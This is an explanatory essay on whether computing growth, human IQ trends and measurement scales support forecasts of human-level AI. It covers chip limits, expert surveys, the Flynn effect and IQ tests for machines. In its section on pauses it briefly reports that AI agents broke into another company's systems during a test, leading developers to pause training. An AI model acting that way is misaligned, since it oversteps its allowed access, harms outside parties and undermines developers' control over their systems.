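Asterisk's *Moore’s law may be coming to an end* breaks down the computing power that goes into training a model:

c = training time × number of cores × peak FLOP per second × utilisation rate.

A core here is a processor, nowadays usually a GPU, a chip that does many calculations at once. Utilisation is the share of its top speed that a core achieves in practice. Only the third factor depends directly on better chips. A company can raise the first two by spending more, and the fourth by writing better software.

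Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* puts the growth in training computation at about fourfold a year, or two doublings. Epoch's researchers also estimated in 2024 that better methods had halved the computation needed to train a language model to a given standard about every eight months, which is equivalent to another one and a half doublings a year. More computation therefore accounts for 57 per cent of the combined three and a half doublings, and better methods account for 43 per cent.

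Faster chips account for only part of that 57 per cent. If the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two years, chips contribute half a doubling a year, which is one seventh of the total. The other one and a half doublings in the 57 per cent come mostly from companies spending more money, and nothing about the technology guarantees that spending will keep growing.

Progress in methods depends partly on computing power, because researchers find better methods by running experiments on computers. Gray noticed in 1999 that faster and cheaper machines had made research on machine intelligence much easier. But easier research doesn't guarantee that results will keep pace with the hardware. He estimated that the field's scientific literature doubled every five years while performance for the price doubled every year, so in a decade the literature would grow fourfold and performance for the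 price a thousandfold.

Performance can improve far more slowly than hardware, even when the methods are on the right track. The speech recognition programs Gray described got about 95 per cent of words right, and their error rate was falling by about 10 per cent a year. At that pace, it takes just over 15 years to get from 5 errors in 100 words to one. A computer that doubles in power every year becomes about 40,000 times more powerful in that time.

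### Dettmers and Fu on physical limits

Dettmers (2025), in *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, criticised predictions of artificial general intelligence that ignore the physical side of computing. *Quoting Tim Dettmers* (2025) reproduces his complaint that people discuss scaling and better hardware as if they were philosophical thought experiments, although "computation is physical". He later debated the question with Dan Fu, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego. The summary of The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026) lists his main points as diminishing returns, the difficulty of moving data, and the claim that GPUs will not improve meaningfully.

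The von Neumann bottleneck is the delay that arises because a processor keeps most of its data in a separate memory and has to fetch them before it can calculate. Suppose a chip can do 10^15 operations a second but fetch only 3 × 10^12 bytes a second. To stay busy, it has to do more than 300 operations on each byte. A language model writing a single reply uses each of its adjustable numbers about once per token, for one multiplication and one addition. If each number takes up one byte, the chip does two operations per byte and works at less than 1 per cent of its top speed, so doubling the speed of its arithmetic would hardly speed up the reply.

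Engineers can avoid some of this idle time by having the chip answer many users at once, so that each number it fetches serves many conversations. With 50 conversations, the same chip could reach about 30 per cent of its top speed. The gain is limited because the chip must also fetch a separate record of each conversation, but it shows that idle hardware can be partly a software problem.

Fu replies that much of the existing hardware's capacity goes unused. He also works at Together AI, a company that sells computing for AI, where he leads the team that writes kernels, the low-level programs that run on GPUs. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises his argument that leading training runs often use only about 20 per cent of their chips' capacity, and deployed models often use less than 10 per cent. Training with four-bit numbers, which are shorter and quicker to process, would bring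 further efficiency gains. Fu also calls existing models a lagging indicator, because developers trained them on older hardware, before clusters of more than 100,000 of the latest GPUs came into use.

Engineers can put unused capacity to work only once. Going from 20 per cent utilisation to a perfect 100 would multiply computing power by five, or 2.3 doublings. Training computation has been growing by two doublings a year, so even perfect software would supply only about fourteen months of growth at that pace. If chips were the only other source of growth, at half a doubling a year, the same gain would equal nearly five years of growth.

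Dettmers and Fu are both experts on efficiency, but they disagree about how much further it can improve. Dettmers is known for methods that run models on numbers with fewer bits. He writes that he left that field in 2024 partly because its returns were diminishing. Fu expects that designing hardware and software together will improve efficiency by another order of magnitude. The Capabilities Index rose by 17 points between August 2025 and September 2026, with no sign of a slowdown. That is consistent with Fu's remark about lagging models, but it hardly tests a claim about how good chips will be in ten years.

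In undated forum comments under the name tim_dettmers, Dettmers argued that the brain performs far more computation than any classical computer ever will, using only about 20 watts. He wrote that a silicon copy would overheat and that nobody could manufacture it.

Carlsmith's estimates of the brain's computing power suggest how much more energy-efficient it is than a GPU. His middle estimate is 10^15 FLOP per second, which on the brain's 20 watts comes to 5 × 10^13 per watt. The V100, the GPU he used as a benchmark, does about 10^14 on 300 watts, which would make the brain about 150 times more efficient. The ratio is only 1.5 at the bottom of his range and 15,000 at the top. But a machine that matches people doesn't have to be as small as a brain or run on 20 watts. Ten V100s would reach 10^15 FLOP per second on 3 kilowatts, about as much as an electric kettle uses.

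Dettmers also wrote that memory with even a few extra layers was so hard to make that it was barely economical. Manufacturers have since raised that manufacturing limit, and now sell stacks of eight or twelve layers in bulk for AI chips. The stacks remain expensive, and a shortage of them can hold up everything else.

His argument supports a practical delay in building human-level machines, perhaps a very long one if nobody finds a good substitute for silicon. Although his title sounds like a claim that such machines are impossible, his argument is about heat, memory and cost in silicon chips, and doesn't show that physics forbids them. If the brain computes as densely as he thinks, physics allows at least one system that does so, and someone might one day build another out of different materials.

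### Limits of supply

Epoch's study of scaling examines whether limits on electric power, chip production and data, or communication delays, will stop training runs from growing. It concludes that a run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP will probably be feasible by 2030, and that the resulting progress could be as great as that from GPT-2, which wrote rudimentary text in 2019, to GPT-4 in 2023. The study mostly leaves aside whether anyone will pay hundreds of billions of dollars for such a run.

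A rough calculation shows why power matters. A chip with a top speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, running for nine months at the 20 per cent utilisation Fu mentions, completes about 4.7 × 10^21 FLOP. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP therefore needs about 43 million such chips. At one kilowatt each, they draw 43 gigawatts, the output of about 43 large nuclear reactors. Doubling the utilisation would halve that, and better chips would reduce it further. The efficiency Fu hopes for would therefore make a practical difference, even though it cannot keep growth going for long.

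Adding chips eventually stops making larger training runs possible. Each step of training has to finish before the next begins, and signals take time to travel between chips and through the layers of a model. Epoch estimates that these delays would cap a training run at between 3 × 10^30 and 10^32 FLOP. If training compute grew fourfold each year from 2 × 10^29 FLOP, it would reach that limit within two to four and a half years. A different training method might raise the limit.

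Chips may stop improving at about the same time. In Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance*, a model based on transistor size and the number of cores predicts that progress in GPUs will end between roughly 2027 and 2035, because transistors cannot shrink much further. It puts the limit for one chip of the present type at between 10^14 and 10^15 FLOP per second in single precision (32-bit numbers). One to ten such chips would supply Carlsmith's 10^15, so machines could still match the brain's computing power under this limit. But each further gain in training computation would be more expensive, because it would require buying more chips.

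Training data can also run short. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, points out that mixture-of-experts models, which save computation by using only some of their adjustable numbers for each token, need more training text for each number they use. To make the best use of its computation, a model that uses one in eight of its numbers needs about three times as much text per active number as an ordinary model, and one that uses one in 32 needs about six times as much. Developers who save computation this way therefore need more text, and the supply of good text is limited.

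The post also discusses reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model attempts problems whose answers a program can check and learns from its successes. This training might only make a model more reliable at tasks it could already do once in a few hundred tries. A model that solves a problem in 0.5 per cent of attempts has about an 87 per cent chance of at least one success in 400, but a model that never succeeds has nothing to learn from. According to the post, such a limit would be crippling, because models often fail important tasks even with 400 tries. Whether the limit exists is an empirical question, and longer or more varied training may overcome it.

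### What a slowdown would do to a forecast

The growth rates above allow a rough estimate of the delay. Suppose performance depends on the combined effect of computation and methods, which now doubles three and a half times a year, and that some goal is ten years away at this pace. The length of the delay depends on what happens to research when growth in computing slows.

| What changes | Years to the goal if methods improve as before | Years if methods slow down in proportion to computing |
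|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 10 |
| Spending stops rising, chips keep improving | 17.5 | 40 |
| Spending and chips both stop | 23 | No arrival |

In the middle row, growth in computation falls from two doublings a year to half a doubling. If research on methods slows by the same factor, the total falls from 3.5 doublings a year to under 0.9, and progress that would have taken ten years takes forty. The model is crude, and the truth probably lies between the columns, since researchers with a fixed supply of computers would still have ideas. But investors losing patience would be enough to turn a decade into several, even if there were no mathematical barrier.

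"No arrival" in the last row doesn't mean that human-level machines are impossible in principle. Growth in computing power could resume if someone invented a better chip or bought more of the old ones.

### Pauses

Companies can also choose to pause training. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

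In September OpenAI went further. The Associated Press (2026) reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models* that the company had paused training and would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

The companies stopped because of what their models had done, not because the models had stopped improving. Such pauses are therefore defeaters in Chalmers's sense and aren't evidence of a ceiling on performance. A pause of a few weeks makes little difference to a forecast measured in decades, but an international ban could make a large one. The growth of computing power can't be used to predict whether governments will agree on a ban or how long it would last.

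### Expert forecasts for this century

The Forecasting Research Institute asks panels of experts and of superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions, about the future of AI. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a survey from April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. To qualify, a system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, which is far more demanding than passing a test by typed conversation.

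If human-level machines arrive this century, the median expert expects them in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Together, the experts' two medians suggest about a 40 per cent chance before 2050, 40 per cent between 2050 and 2100, and 20 per cent later or never. These figures are approximate, because the two medians may come from different people. Even so, they make a wait of more than two decades look more likely than not, so expecting a long delay is not eccentric.

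Anyone who shares these forecasts also can't consider impossibility very likely. If no machine can ever do this work as well as people, none will do it before 2100. Someone who thinks there is an 80 per cent chance of arrival by 2100 can therefore give impossibility a chance of at most 20 per cent. They should give it less, because the 20 per cent also has to cover slow research, a collapse in investment, bans, wars and a panel that cannot agree.

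Suppose someone sees a 20 per cent chance that no human-level machine will exist by 2100, with 5 per cent for impossibility and 15 per cent for all other explanations. If 2100 comes without such a machine, the probability that it is impossible rises to 5/20, or 25 per cent. The other 75 per cent would still go to explanations in which the machine was possible all along.

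## How far human abilities have stayed flat: the Flynn effect

Premise 2 of the argument from computing power treats human ability as a fixed level that machines approach. If the human score H is rising, machines have further to go. Suppose a machine is 50 points behind people on some test and gains 5 points a decade. It catches up in 100 years if H stays flat, and never catches up if H also rises by 5 points a decade. If H rises by 3 points a decade, about the rate at which average IQ scores rose in the twentieth century, the machine catches up in 250 years.

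### How researchers detect the rise

Because of norming, published averages don't show the rise. Ulric Neisser's *Rising Scores on IQ tests* explains how researchers get around this. The makers of the Wechsler Intelligence Scale for Children (WISC), first published in 1949, released new versions in 1974 and 1991 and scored each against a new sample of children. Researchers give two versions to the same people, who almost always score higher on the older one.

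Suppose a group of children averages 100 on the 1974 norms and 108 on the 1949 norms. The same children took both tests, so the extra 8 points must come from a difference between the samples used to set the norms. If both samples represented the population equally well, the children of 1949 scored 8 points lower than those of 1974, a rise of about 3 points a decade. The comparison is simpler when an army gives every conscript the same test for decades, because researchers can compare the number of correct answers directly.

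Psychologists had noticed rising IQ scores by the middle of the century, but most blamed statistical artefacts or poor sampling. In 1984 Flynn combined 73 studies of about 7,500 people aged 2 to 48. The results implied that white Americans had gained 14 points between 1932 and 1978. This was puzzling because scores on the Scholastic Aptitude Test, which American colleges use for admissions, were falling in the last part of that period.

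In 1987 Flynn extended the work to other countries. In *Solving the IQ Puzzle*, he recalls opening a letter in November 1984 that showed Dutch men had made enormous gains in a single generation. Dutch conscripts gained about 21 IQ points between 1952 and 1982, more than twice the American rate. He concluded that either children had become far brighter than their parents or IQ tests were, at least in some circumstances, poor measures of intelligence.

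### How large the rise has been

A 2014 meta-analysis pooled many more results, from 285 studies in which a total of 14,031 people took two tests with different norms. It found an average rise of 2.3 points a decade across all the tests, and 2.9 for the Wechsler and Stanford-Binet tests, the two best-known families of IQ test.

In *One Century of Global IQ Gains*, Pietschnig and Voracek (2015) analysed 271 samples covering 3,987,892 people in 31 countries from 1909 to 2013. They separated fluid ability from crystallised ability. Fluid ability is reasoning that needs little prior knowledge, such as continuing a series of numbers, while crystallised ability depends on knowledge, such as vocabulary. Fluid scores rose by 4.1 points a decade and crystallised scores by 2.1. Scores on full test batteries, which mix the two, rose by 2.8. The pace varied widely over the century.

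| Fluid ability | Points a decade | Crystallised ability | Points a decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1924–1935 | 9.3 | 1912–1937 | 2.6 |
| 1935–1938 | 5.8 | 1937–1948 | 0.4 |
| 1938–1952 | 2.0 | 1948–1962 | 3.6 |
| 1952–1985 | 4.3 | 1962–1987 | 3.0 |
| 1985–2013 | 2.2 | 1987–2011 | 0.4 |

The early figures are less reliable than the later ones because far fewer people took tests in the 1920s. The people tested were also young, with an average age of 17.5, so the figures are weaker evidence about older adults.

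If IQ scores rose by a steady 3 points a decade from 1950, when Turing published his paper, to 2026, the total gain would be about 23 points, or one and a half standard deviations. That would be far from flat compared with the differences between people. The average person of 2026 would score higher than about 94 per cent of people in 1950, and the average person of 1950 would score 77 on the 2026 norms.

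Twenty-three points is probably too high, because the rise slowed. At the rates in the table, fluid ability rose about 21 points between 1950 and 2013, and crystallised ability rose about 13 between 1950 and 2011. Even a 13-point rise would put the average person in 2011 above roughly 80 per cent of people in 1950.

In Denmark, the gains from the 1950s to the 1980s were largest among low scorers, according to *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries*, a review from June 2026. Where that pattern holds, the level a machine must reach to match the average person has risen more than the level it must reach to match the best people.

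### The slowdown and the reversal

IQ scores have stopped rising in several countries and fallen in some. *The secular trend of intelligence test scores*, a study of Danish conscripts, cites a review that found declines in seven European countries among people tested between 1975 and 2012. *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g* lists reports of stagnation in Australia and reversals in Norway and Austria. The reports it lists for the United States disagree, with some finding slower gains and others a reversal.

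Norway has some of the best evidence, because nearly all young men there had to take the army's intelligence test. *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused* (Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg, 2018) uses the scores of men born between 1962 and 1991. Average scores rose up to the men born in 1975 and then fell.

One proposed explanation for such declines is genetic. If less able parents have more children, the average could fall over generations, though better schools and food might hide the fall for a while. This would change the mix of families in the next generation, but it would not make younger brothers score worse than older ones, because full brothers draw their genes at random from the same two parents. Bratsberg and Rogeberg therefore looked for the trend among brothers.

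The rise and fall in IQ scores also appeared among brothers in the same family. *Norwegian IQ scores are falling* (Bratsberg, 2019) describes two versions of this comparison. The simpler one adjusted for birth order, since younger brothers typically score a little lower, and found both the rise and the fall, though the fall was much smaller than the one between families. The second used families whose first two children were boys. It also adjusted for changes over time in the effect of birth order, for the tendency of a top scorer's brothers to score closer to the average, and for missing scores, which became more common among men whose brothers scored low. With these corrections, the trends within and between families matched.

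The full match depends on the corrections, but even the simpler comparison is hard to explain genetically. Bratsberg adds that low-scoring men in the data did not have more children than others. The cause must be something in the environment that changes over time and affects brothers differently depending on when they were born. The comparison doesn't identify what it is.

In 2023 Dworak and colleagues reported on nearly 400,000 American adults who had taken a free online test between 2006 and 2018. Scores fell on verbal reasoning, visual patterns, and series of letters and numbers, but rose on mentally rotating three-dimensional shapes. These trends are less secure than the Norwegian ones because the kind of people who choose to take the test may change from year to year. According to *Wait, Where’s the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?*, Dworak's group also warned that higher scores don't mean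 younger generations are smarter in practice, and the same caution applies to lower scores.

*Generational IQ test score changes and the positive manifold of intelligence*, published in 2025, covers Austrian air force pilots and air traffic controllers. Between 1992 and 2007, scores rose on all twelve parts of the test. Only three parts had data up to 2016, and over that longer period verbal fluency rose by 0.32 points a year while verbal analogies fell by 0.30. The samples contain only about 200 people. The largest early gain was 2.37 points a year, in verbal arithmetic. Over fifteen years that would come to about 36 points, more than Pietschnig and Voracek found for the world in a century. Changes in who applied, or in how they prepared, probably explain much of this gain.

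The Survey of Adult Skills, run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), provides a check that doesn't rely on IQ tests. It sets adults practical tasks such as finding information in a text or reading a graph. The latest round, published in December 2024, tested about 160,000 people aged 16 to 65 in 31 countries and economies. Over roughly a decade, average literacy rose significantly only in Finland and Denmark, and elsewhere it stayed level or fell. Populations also aged and changed through migration over that period, so a lower average doesn't mean individuals lost skill. Still, the results fit the near halt in crystallised ability after 1987 much better than they fit a continuing rise of 3 points a decade.

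### Possible causes

Pietschnig and Voracek compared the proposed causes with the pattern of gains. Education clearly contributes. Studies covering about 600,000 people suggest that each extra year of schooling adds one to five IQ points. But schooling should help most on questions that require knowledge, and the largest gains were in reasoning. Children too young for school have also made gains.

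Three findings count against the idea that television, computers and video games caused the large gains in fluid ability by training people to analyse pictures. The fastest gains came before most homes had any of these. Children in rural Kenya gained about 1.8 points a year between 1984 and 1998 with little access to such technology. Expert video game players also did no better than others on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test of reasoning with visual patterns.

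Better food and fewer infections could explain IQ gains that begin in infancy and slow once most people are healthy, but they can't easily explain why adults gained more than children. Removing lead from petrol and paint may have added 4 or 5 points in the United States since the 1970s, but it came too late to explain the earlier rise. Marriage between people from more distant communities could account for at most about 3 points in fifty years.

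Pietschnig and Voracek attribute the general course of the gains mainly to a slower pace of life, in which people have fewer children and invest more in each. They attribute the differences between abilities to growing prosperity and to social multipliers, meaning that when some people reason better, they challenge the people around them, who then improve too. The evidence is indirect, since they inferred these causes from how well each theory fits the pattern of gains. But nearly all the serious candidates are environmental, which agrees with the result from Norwegian brothers.

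### What rose

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists summarise this tendency as general intelligence, or *g*, and call a test's correlation with it the test's g-loading. If *g* alone had risen, scores would have risen in proportion to g-loadings. A rise of one standard deviation in *g* would add 12 IQ points to scores on a test with a loading of 0.8, and 7.5 points on one with a loading of 0.5.

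The gains don't follow that pattern. Reason's *Americans' Average IQs Up 18 Points in 50 Years* quotes Flynn's comparison of two parts of the WISC that are both good measures of *g*. Between 1947 and 2002, American children gained 24 points on Similarities, which asks what two things have in common, and only 2 points on Information, which asks for general knowledge.

*To g or Not to g?*, a study from August 2026, reaches a similar result with 1,187 young people who took three versions of the WISC between 1957 and 1999. Scores on puzzles and visual tasks rose more than their g-loadings predicted, and scores on verbal tasks rose less. But the visual gains looked larger than the verbal ones only in comparisons between versions of the test. In comparisons by children's year of birth, they looked slightly smaller.

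The Austrian data in *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g* support the same conclusion. Between 2005 and 2018, scores rose while the correlations between different abilities weakened. If everyone had gained the same amount of *g*, the correlations would have stayed the same, because adding a constant to every score does not change how the scores vary together. The correlations may have weakened because people have become more specialised.

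Some of the gain may come from people being better at taking tests. On a multiple-choice test with eight options per question, someone who guesses at 16 hard questions instead of leaving them blank will get two right on average. Pietschnig and Voracek cite direct evidence that guessing has increased and raised scores. But substantial gains remain after researchers correct for guessing, and scores were already rising before multiple-choice group tests became common. Practice also has a limited effect, since children who take the same test twice usually gain only five or six points, about a quarter of the 23 points that the steady rate implies for 1950 to 2026.

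Flynn attributes the gains to a change in habits of thought. A person today who is asked what a dog and a rabbit have in common is likely to answer that both are mammals, which earns full credit. Someone a century ago might have said that you use dogs to hunt rabbits. That person knew plenty about both animals but wasn't used to sorting the world into abstract classes. This explanation accounts for the gap between Similarities and Information better than a rise in *g* does, and it means the gains can be real even though earlier generations weren't stupid. Someone who scores 77 on today's norms would often struggle at school, yet nobody thinks half the adults of 1950 were in that position.

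In 1987 Flynn argued that if the gains in IQ scores were gains in intelligence, there should have been a cultural renaissance, and nobody had noticed one. Others have cited younger chess champions and growing numbers of patents and scientific papers as evidence of greater ability. This evidence is weak, because chess players now train with better materials and there are many more scientists than there used to be.

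### Measurement invariance

To compare the ability of two generations, a test has to work in the same way for both. A common model gives a person's expected score on part j of a test as

E(xⱼ) = aⱼ + bⱼθ,

where θ is the person's ability, aⱼ reflects how easy that part is, and bⱼ is how strongly it depends on θ. The test has *measurement invariance* across generations if aⱼ and bⱼ are the same for both. Then people with equal ability have equal expected scores, whenever they were born.

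Scores on a vocabulary test can fall from one generation to the next even if verbal ability hasn't changed. Suppose a test has 40 words, and the average person in each of two generations knows 80 per cent of the words in current use. The older generation averages 32 correct answers. By the time the younger generation takes the test, four of the words have gone out of use, and only 30 per cent of its members know each one. Its average is 0.8 × 36 + 0.3 × 4 = 30. If the standard deviation is 5 words, this 2-word drop looks like a loss of 6 IQ points.

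The Nordic review attributes part of the decline in Norway to arithmetic and vocabulary scores, which fell sharply from the mid-1990s. It cites researchers who blame outdated words and people's reliance on digital tools for calculation. It also cites a recent study of measurement invariance in the Norwegian armed forces, which suggests that changes in how the test works, along with greater specialisation, may explain the trends better than changes in intelligence. This is consistent with the comparison of brothers, because a word going out of use is a change in the environment that affects a younger brother more than an older one.

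Without invariance, we can't conclude from the rise that θ rose by 23 points, or from the reversal that θ is falling. But when a machine is compared with people on a specified test, the human score H is the number of questions people get right, for whatever reason. If people now score higher on an old test because they guess more or think more abstractly, H on that test has still gone up. A defender of premise 2 therefore can't dismiss the Flynn effect by arguing that intelligence stayed the same.

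The Flynn effect may hardly matter for other tests, such as the Turing test. A Turing test examines conversation, and nobody has shown that people converse much better than they did in 1950. People's gains on Similarities might help them answer some of the judge's questions better, but their small gains on Information suggest that they would do little better on others.

### What has stayed the same

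Average test scores have not been flat, so premise 2 is false if it is about them. It is much closer to true of the brain, because 1950 to 2026 spans only about three generations, too few for much genetic change. Bratsberg also considers any genetic effect on the Norwegian scores negligible. Kurzweil's version of the premise is about the brain, so the changes in test scores do not refute it.

Even the brain has changed slightly. People in rich countries have grown taller, probably because they eat better, and better nutrition is associated with slightly larger heads. But even if brains had grown by a tenth, which is a generous assumption, the computing power needed to match one would rise only from 10^14 to 1.1 × 10^14 instructions per second by Moravec's method of scaling by size. Hardware that doubles in speed every two years makes up that difference in just over three months.

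Because the gains came from the environment, they also lend less support to the Impossibility claim. Chalmers's emulation argument concerns a copy of a brain. A copy of someone who grew up in 2026 would have that person's schooling and habits of thought, so it would score as people do now rather than as they did in 1950. More generally, if better teaching and more practice with abstract problems raised H, a machine that learns could use them too.

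For machines to stay below people forever, the human score H would have to keep rising at least as fast as machine scores. That is impossible on a test with a fixed list of questions, because nobody can get more than all of them right. The slowdown in the Flynn effect since the 1980s makes it unlikely even on tests where people score far below the maximum. At most, the Flynn effect could have delayed a machine's success by the time the machine needed to gain the extra points.

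### AI tools and unaided skill

H could also fall. The Norwegian conscripts' arithmetic may already be an example, if people who use calculators get less practice at sums. When machines also help with reading, writing and reasoning, people might lose more of their unaided ability, and a machine could then pass a test without having improved. But a machine that teaches well could raise H.

Experiments have found both effects. Bastani and colleagues studied nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey practising mathematics. Those who could use an ordinary chat program based on GPT-4 did 48 per cent better on the practice problems than students without it, but 17 per cent worse in a later exam with no AI. Another group used a version that, instead of answers, gave hints prepared with teachers. They did 127 per cent better in practice, and in the exam they did about as well as students who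 had practised without AI. So the harm seems to have come from students letting the program do the work, and careful design mostly prevented it.

Kestin and colleagues ran a trial with 194 physics students at Harvard. Those who studied a topic at home with an AI tutor learned about twice as much as those who covered it in a well-run class, and they spent less time on it. However, the tutor followed carefully prepared lessons, and the trial tested students just afterwards, so it didn't measure what they could still do a year later.

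Using AI may also weaken the skills of trained adults. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI before and after the centres introduced an AI system for spotting growths. Across the 1,443 procedures, the share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. This fall is more than twice the usual random error for samples of this size. But the study did not assign patients to the two periods at random, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload could explain some of the fall.

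All three studies lasted months at most and followed particular groups, so they can't show whether a whole population is gaining or losing skill. The Norwegian decline began with men born after 1975, who took the army's test long before OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, so programs like it can't have caused the decline.

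## Whether human and machine progress can be measured on one scale

A chart that shows machines catching up with people needs one vertical axis for both. But the two trends in the argument from computing power are measured in different units, operations per second for machines and IQ points for people.

### Counts and ranks

Operations per second are a count with a true zero, so a machine that does 2 × 10^15 a second is twice as fast as one that does 10^15. An IQ score is a rank among people, written as a number. For someone who outscores a fraction p of the norming sample,

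IQ = 100 + 15z,

where z is the point on a standard bell curve with a fraction p of the curve below it. Outscoring 84 per cent of people gives z = 1 and an IQ of 115. An IQ of 0 doesn't mean an absence of intelligence, and a person with an IQ of 140 is not twice as intelligent as one with 70.

Besold, Hernández-Orallo and Schmid (2015), in *Can machine intelligence be measured in the same way as human intelligence?*, ask what it would mean for a machine to have an IQ of 524. On the IQ scale, that score would be 28 standard deviations above the average, a rank of about one in 10^175. The top rank among the 8 billion people alive corresponds to an IQ of about 195, so a higher score can't be a rank among them.

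Ranks show whether a machine is above or below people, but they are a poor guide to how fast it is catching up. Suppose a machine outscores 10 per cent of people one year, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the year after. Measured in percentages, it is improving steadily and at that rate should reach the average person in two more years. In IQ points, however, the same results are about 81, 87 and 92, and the yearly gain has shrunk from 6.6 points to 4.8.

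The usual way to measure people and machines on one scale is to give them the same test and compare their scores. Computing power then matters only insofar as it affects the machine's score.

### A small program that took IQ tests

The 960-line program from 2003 shows what can go wrong when people and machines are compared on a test made for people. Sanghi and Dowe (2003) gave it twelve I.Q. tests in *A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests*. It scored between 59 and 112.5, with an average of 96.27, and beat 100 on eight of them. Eight of the tests were by the psychologist Hans Eysenck, and the program averaged 105.5 on those and about 78 on the other four.

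The program also had help from Sanghi and Dowe, who retyped most of the questions in a form it could read. For example, "wi..nt" asks for letters that end one word and begin another (such as "se", for "wise" and "sent"), and they entered it as "2-wi-nt". When the program could not attempt a question with n options, such as one about pictures, they gave it 1/n of a mark, the average result of guessing. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo add that the program was an undergraduate project that took a quarter of a semester.

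Dowe and Hernández-Orallo were answering Douglas Detterman, editor of the journal *Intelligence*, who in 2011 had challenged AI researchers to let psychologists compile a set of IQ tests for their machines. They replied that psychologists could certainly find questions the Perl program would fail, but would have to replace them whenever programs improved. Websites already do this with CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters that keep automated programs out. Questions chosen because machines fail them measure how machines differ from people, which may have little to do with intelligence.

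Dowe and Hernández-Orallo's deeper objection is that IQ tests depend on a human population for their norms. Nobody can set equivalent norms for machines, because there is no natural population of machines to sample. They call the idea of an average machine "ridiculous".

The difficulty of each question is also measured by how people perform on it. Yang and Kunda (2023), in *Computational Models of Solving Raven's Progressive Matrices*, describe a test in which each question is usually a grid of shapes with one missing, and the person picks the shape that completes it. The standard version has 60 questions in five sets that get harder, and someone who fails a question is less likely to solve the ones after it. A person's total score therefore shows roughly how hard a question they can solve. But a programmer can write a program that fails the easy questions and solves the hard ones, and its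 total would not show this.

Finally, an IQ test takes an hour or two, but a person's score is evidence about abilities the test doesn't cover, because in people those abilities are correlated with the ones it does. The Perl program scored 112.5 on one of Eysenck's tests and couldn't hold a conversation, whereas a person with that score almost certainly could.

Some programs tend to fail the same questions that people find hard. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) describes CogSketch, a program that researchers use to model human reasoning about shapes. It failed four of the matrices it attempted, all of them among the six that people find hardest. This is probably due in large part to CogSketch's design, and a program built only to get answers right might not show the same pattern.

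The Perl program still passed some of its tests. The objection is to treating its score as a measure of anything beyond the questions it answered.

### Language models on matrix tests

The objection is harder to apply to language models, because nobody built them to take IQ tests. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) describes how Webb and colleagues turned Raven's matrices into grids of digits that a model can read as text. Models consistently chose the right completion. To find out whether models reason as people do, researchers would also have to compare the errors that models and people make, and how the accuracy of each changes as the problems get harder.

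Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, tested ten recent models on matrices presented as pictures and as text. In an earlier study, people averaged 81 per cent on the picture version. In pilots of nine people each, the average on the text version was 43 per cent with eight answer options and 44 per cent when people had to write the answer themselves.

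| Text matrices | Choosing from eight options | Writing the answer |
|---|---|---|
| People (nine in each pilot) | 43% | 44% |
| GPT-5 | 54% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% | 39% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 69% | 56% |

The human baseline is weak because it comes from only nine people. GPT-5's lead of 11 points on multiple choice is less than twice the usual random error, though Grok 4 Fast's lead of 26 points is about four times the error. Haznitrama and colleagues found that models do better with text than with images across their three kinds of test. People did better with images on matrices, so whether a machine has reached the human level can depend on how the examiner presents the problem.

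One result is some evidence against premise 3, that performance rises with computing power. The models that let users switch off step-by-step reasoning, which takes extra computation, scored higher on the multiple-choice text matrices with it off. Haznitrama and colleagues think that long reasoning let the wrong options distract the models.

### Memorised answers

A model's training data may also include the questions it is later tested on. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports tests of six leading models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of academic and professional knowledge. Rewording the questions lowered the models' accuracy by an average of 7 percentage points, and by nearly 20 in law and ethics. About 72.5 per cent of the questions triggered signs of memorisation.

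*Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) found something similar with published questionnaires about personality and values. The 21 models had learned most of the questionnaires' structure, and the more advanced ones could give answers that produced nearly any requested score. Neither study used an IQ test, but many IQ questions are just as easy to find online. A model that has memorised the answers could gain far more than the few points people gain by retaking an IQ test.

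Memorisation probably doesn't explain the results on text matrices, because Haznitrama and colleagues generated the 200 problems with a program. The models did worse on the picture problems, which came from an existing public collection, where memorisation was more likely to help.

The objection to IQ tests for machines therefore holds only in part. Language models can do far more than answer test questions, so a good score is less misleading for them than it was for the Perl program. Haznitrama and colleagues also found a general factor, similar to *g* in people, in data on 156 models. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo had doubted in 2012 that anyone could say whether machines have such a factor. But this factor describes how models differ from one another and doesn't place them on a human scale. A model can also score high on one form of a test and low on another, as the gap between text and pictures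 shows.

### When the norms move

Updating the norms of an IQ test can lower a machine's IQ even if its answers stay the same. Suppose a machine scores 100 on norms from 1990. If people gained 3 points a decade, their average on those norms would be 110.8 by 2026. The machine would then score about 89 on 2026 norms, and would outscore about 24 per cent of people instead of half. The drop would be smaller in countries where this rise in scores, known as the Flynn effect, has slowed, and the machine's IQ would go up in countries where scores have fallen.

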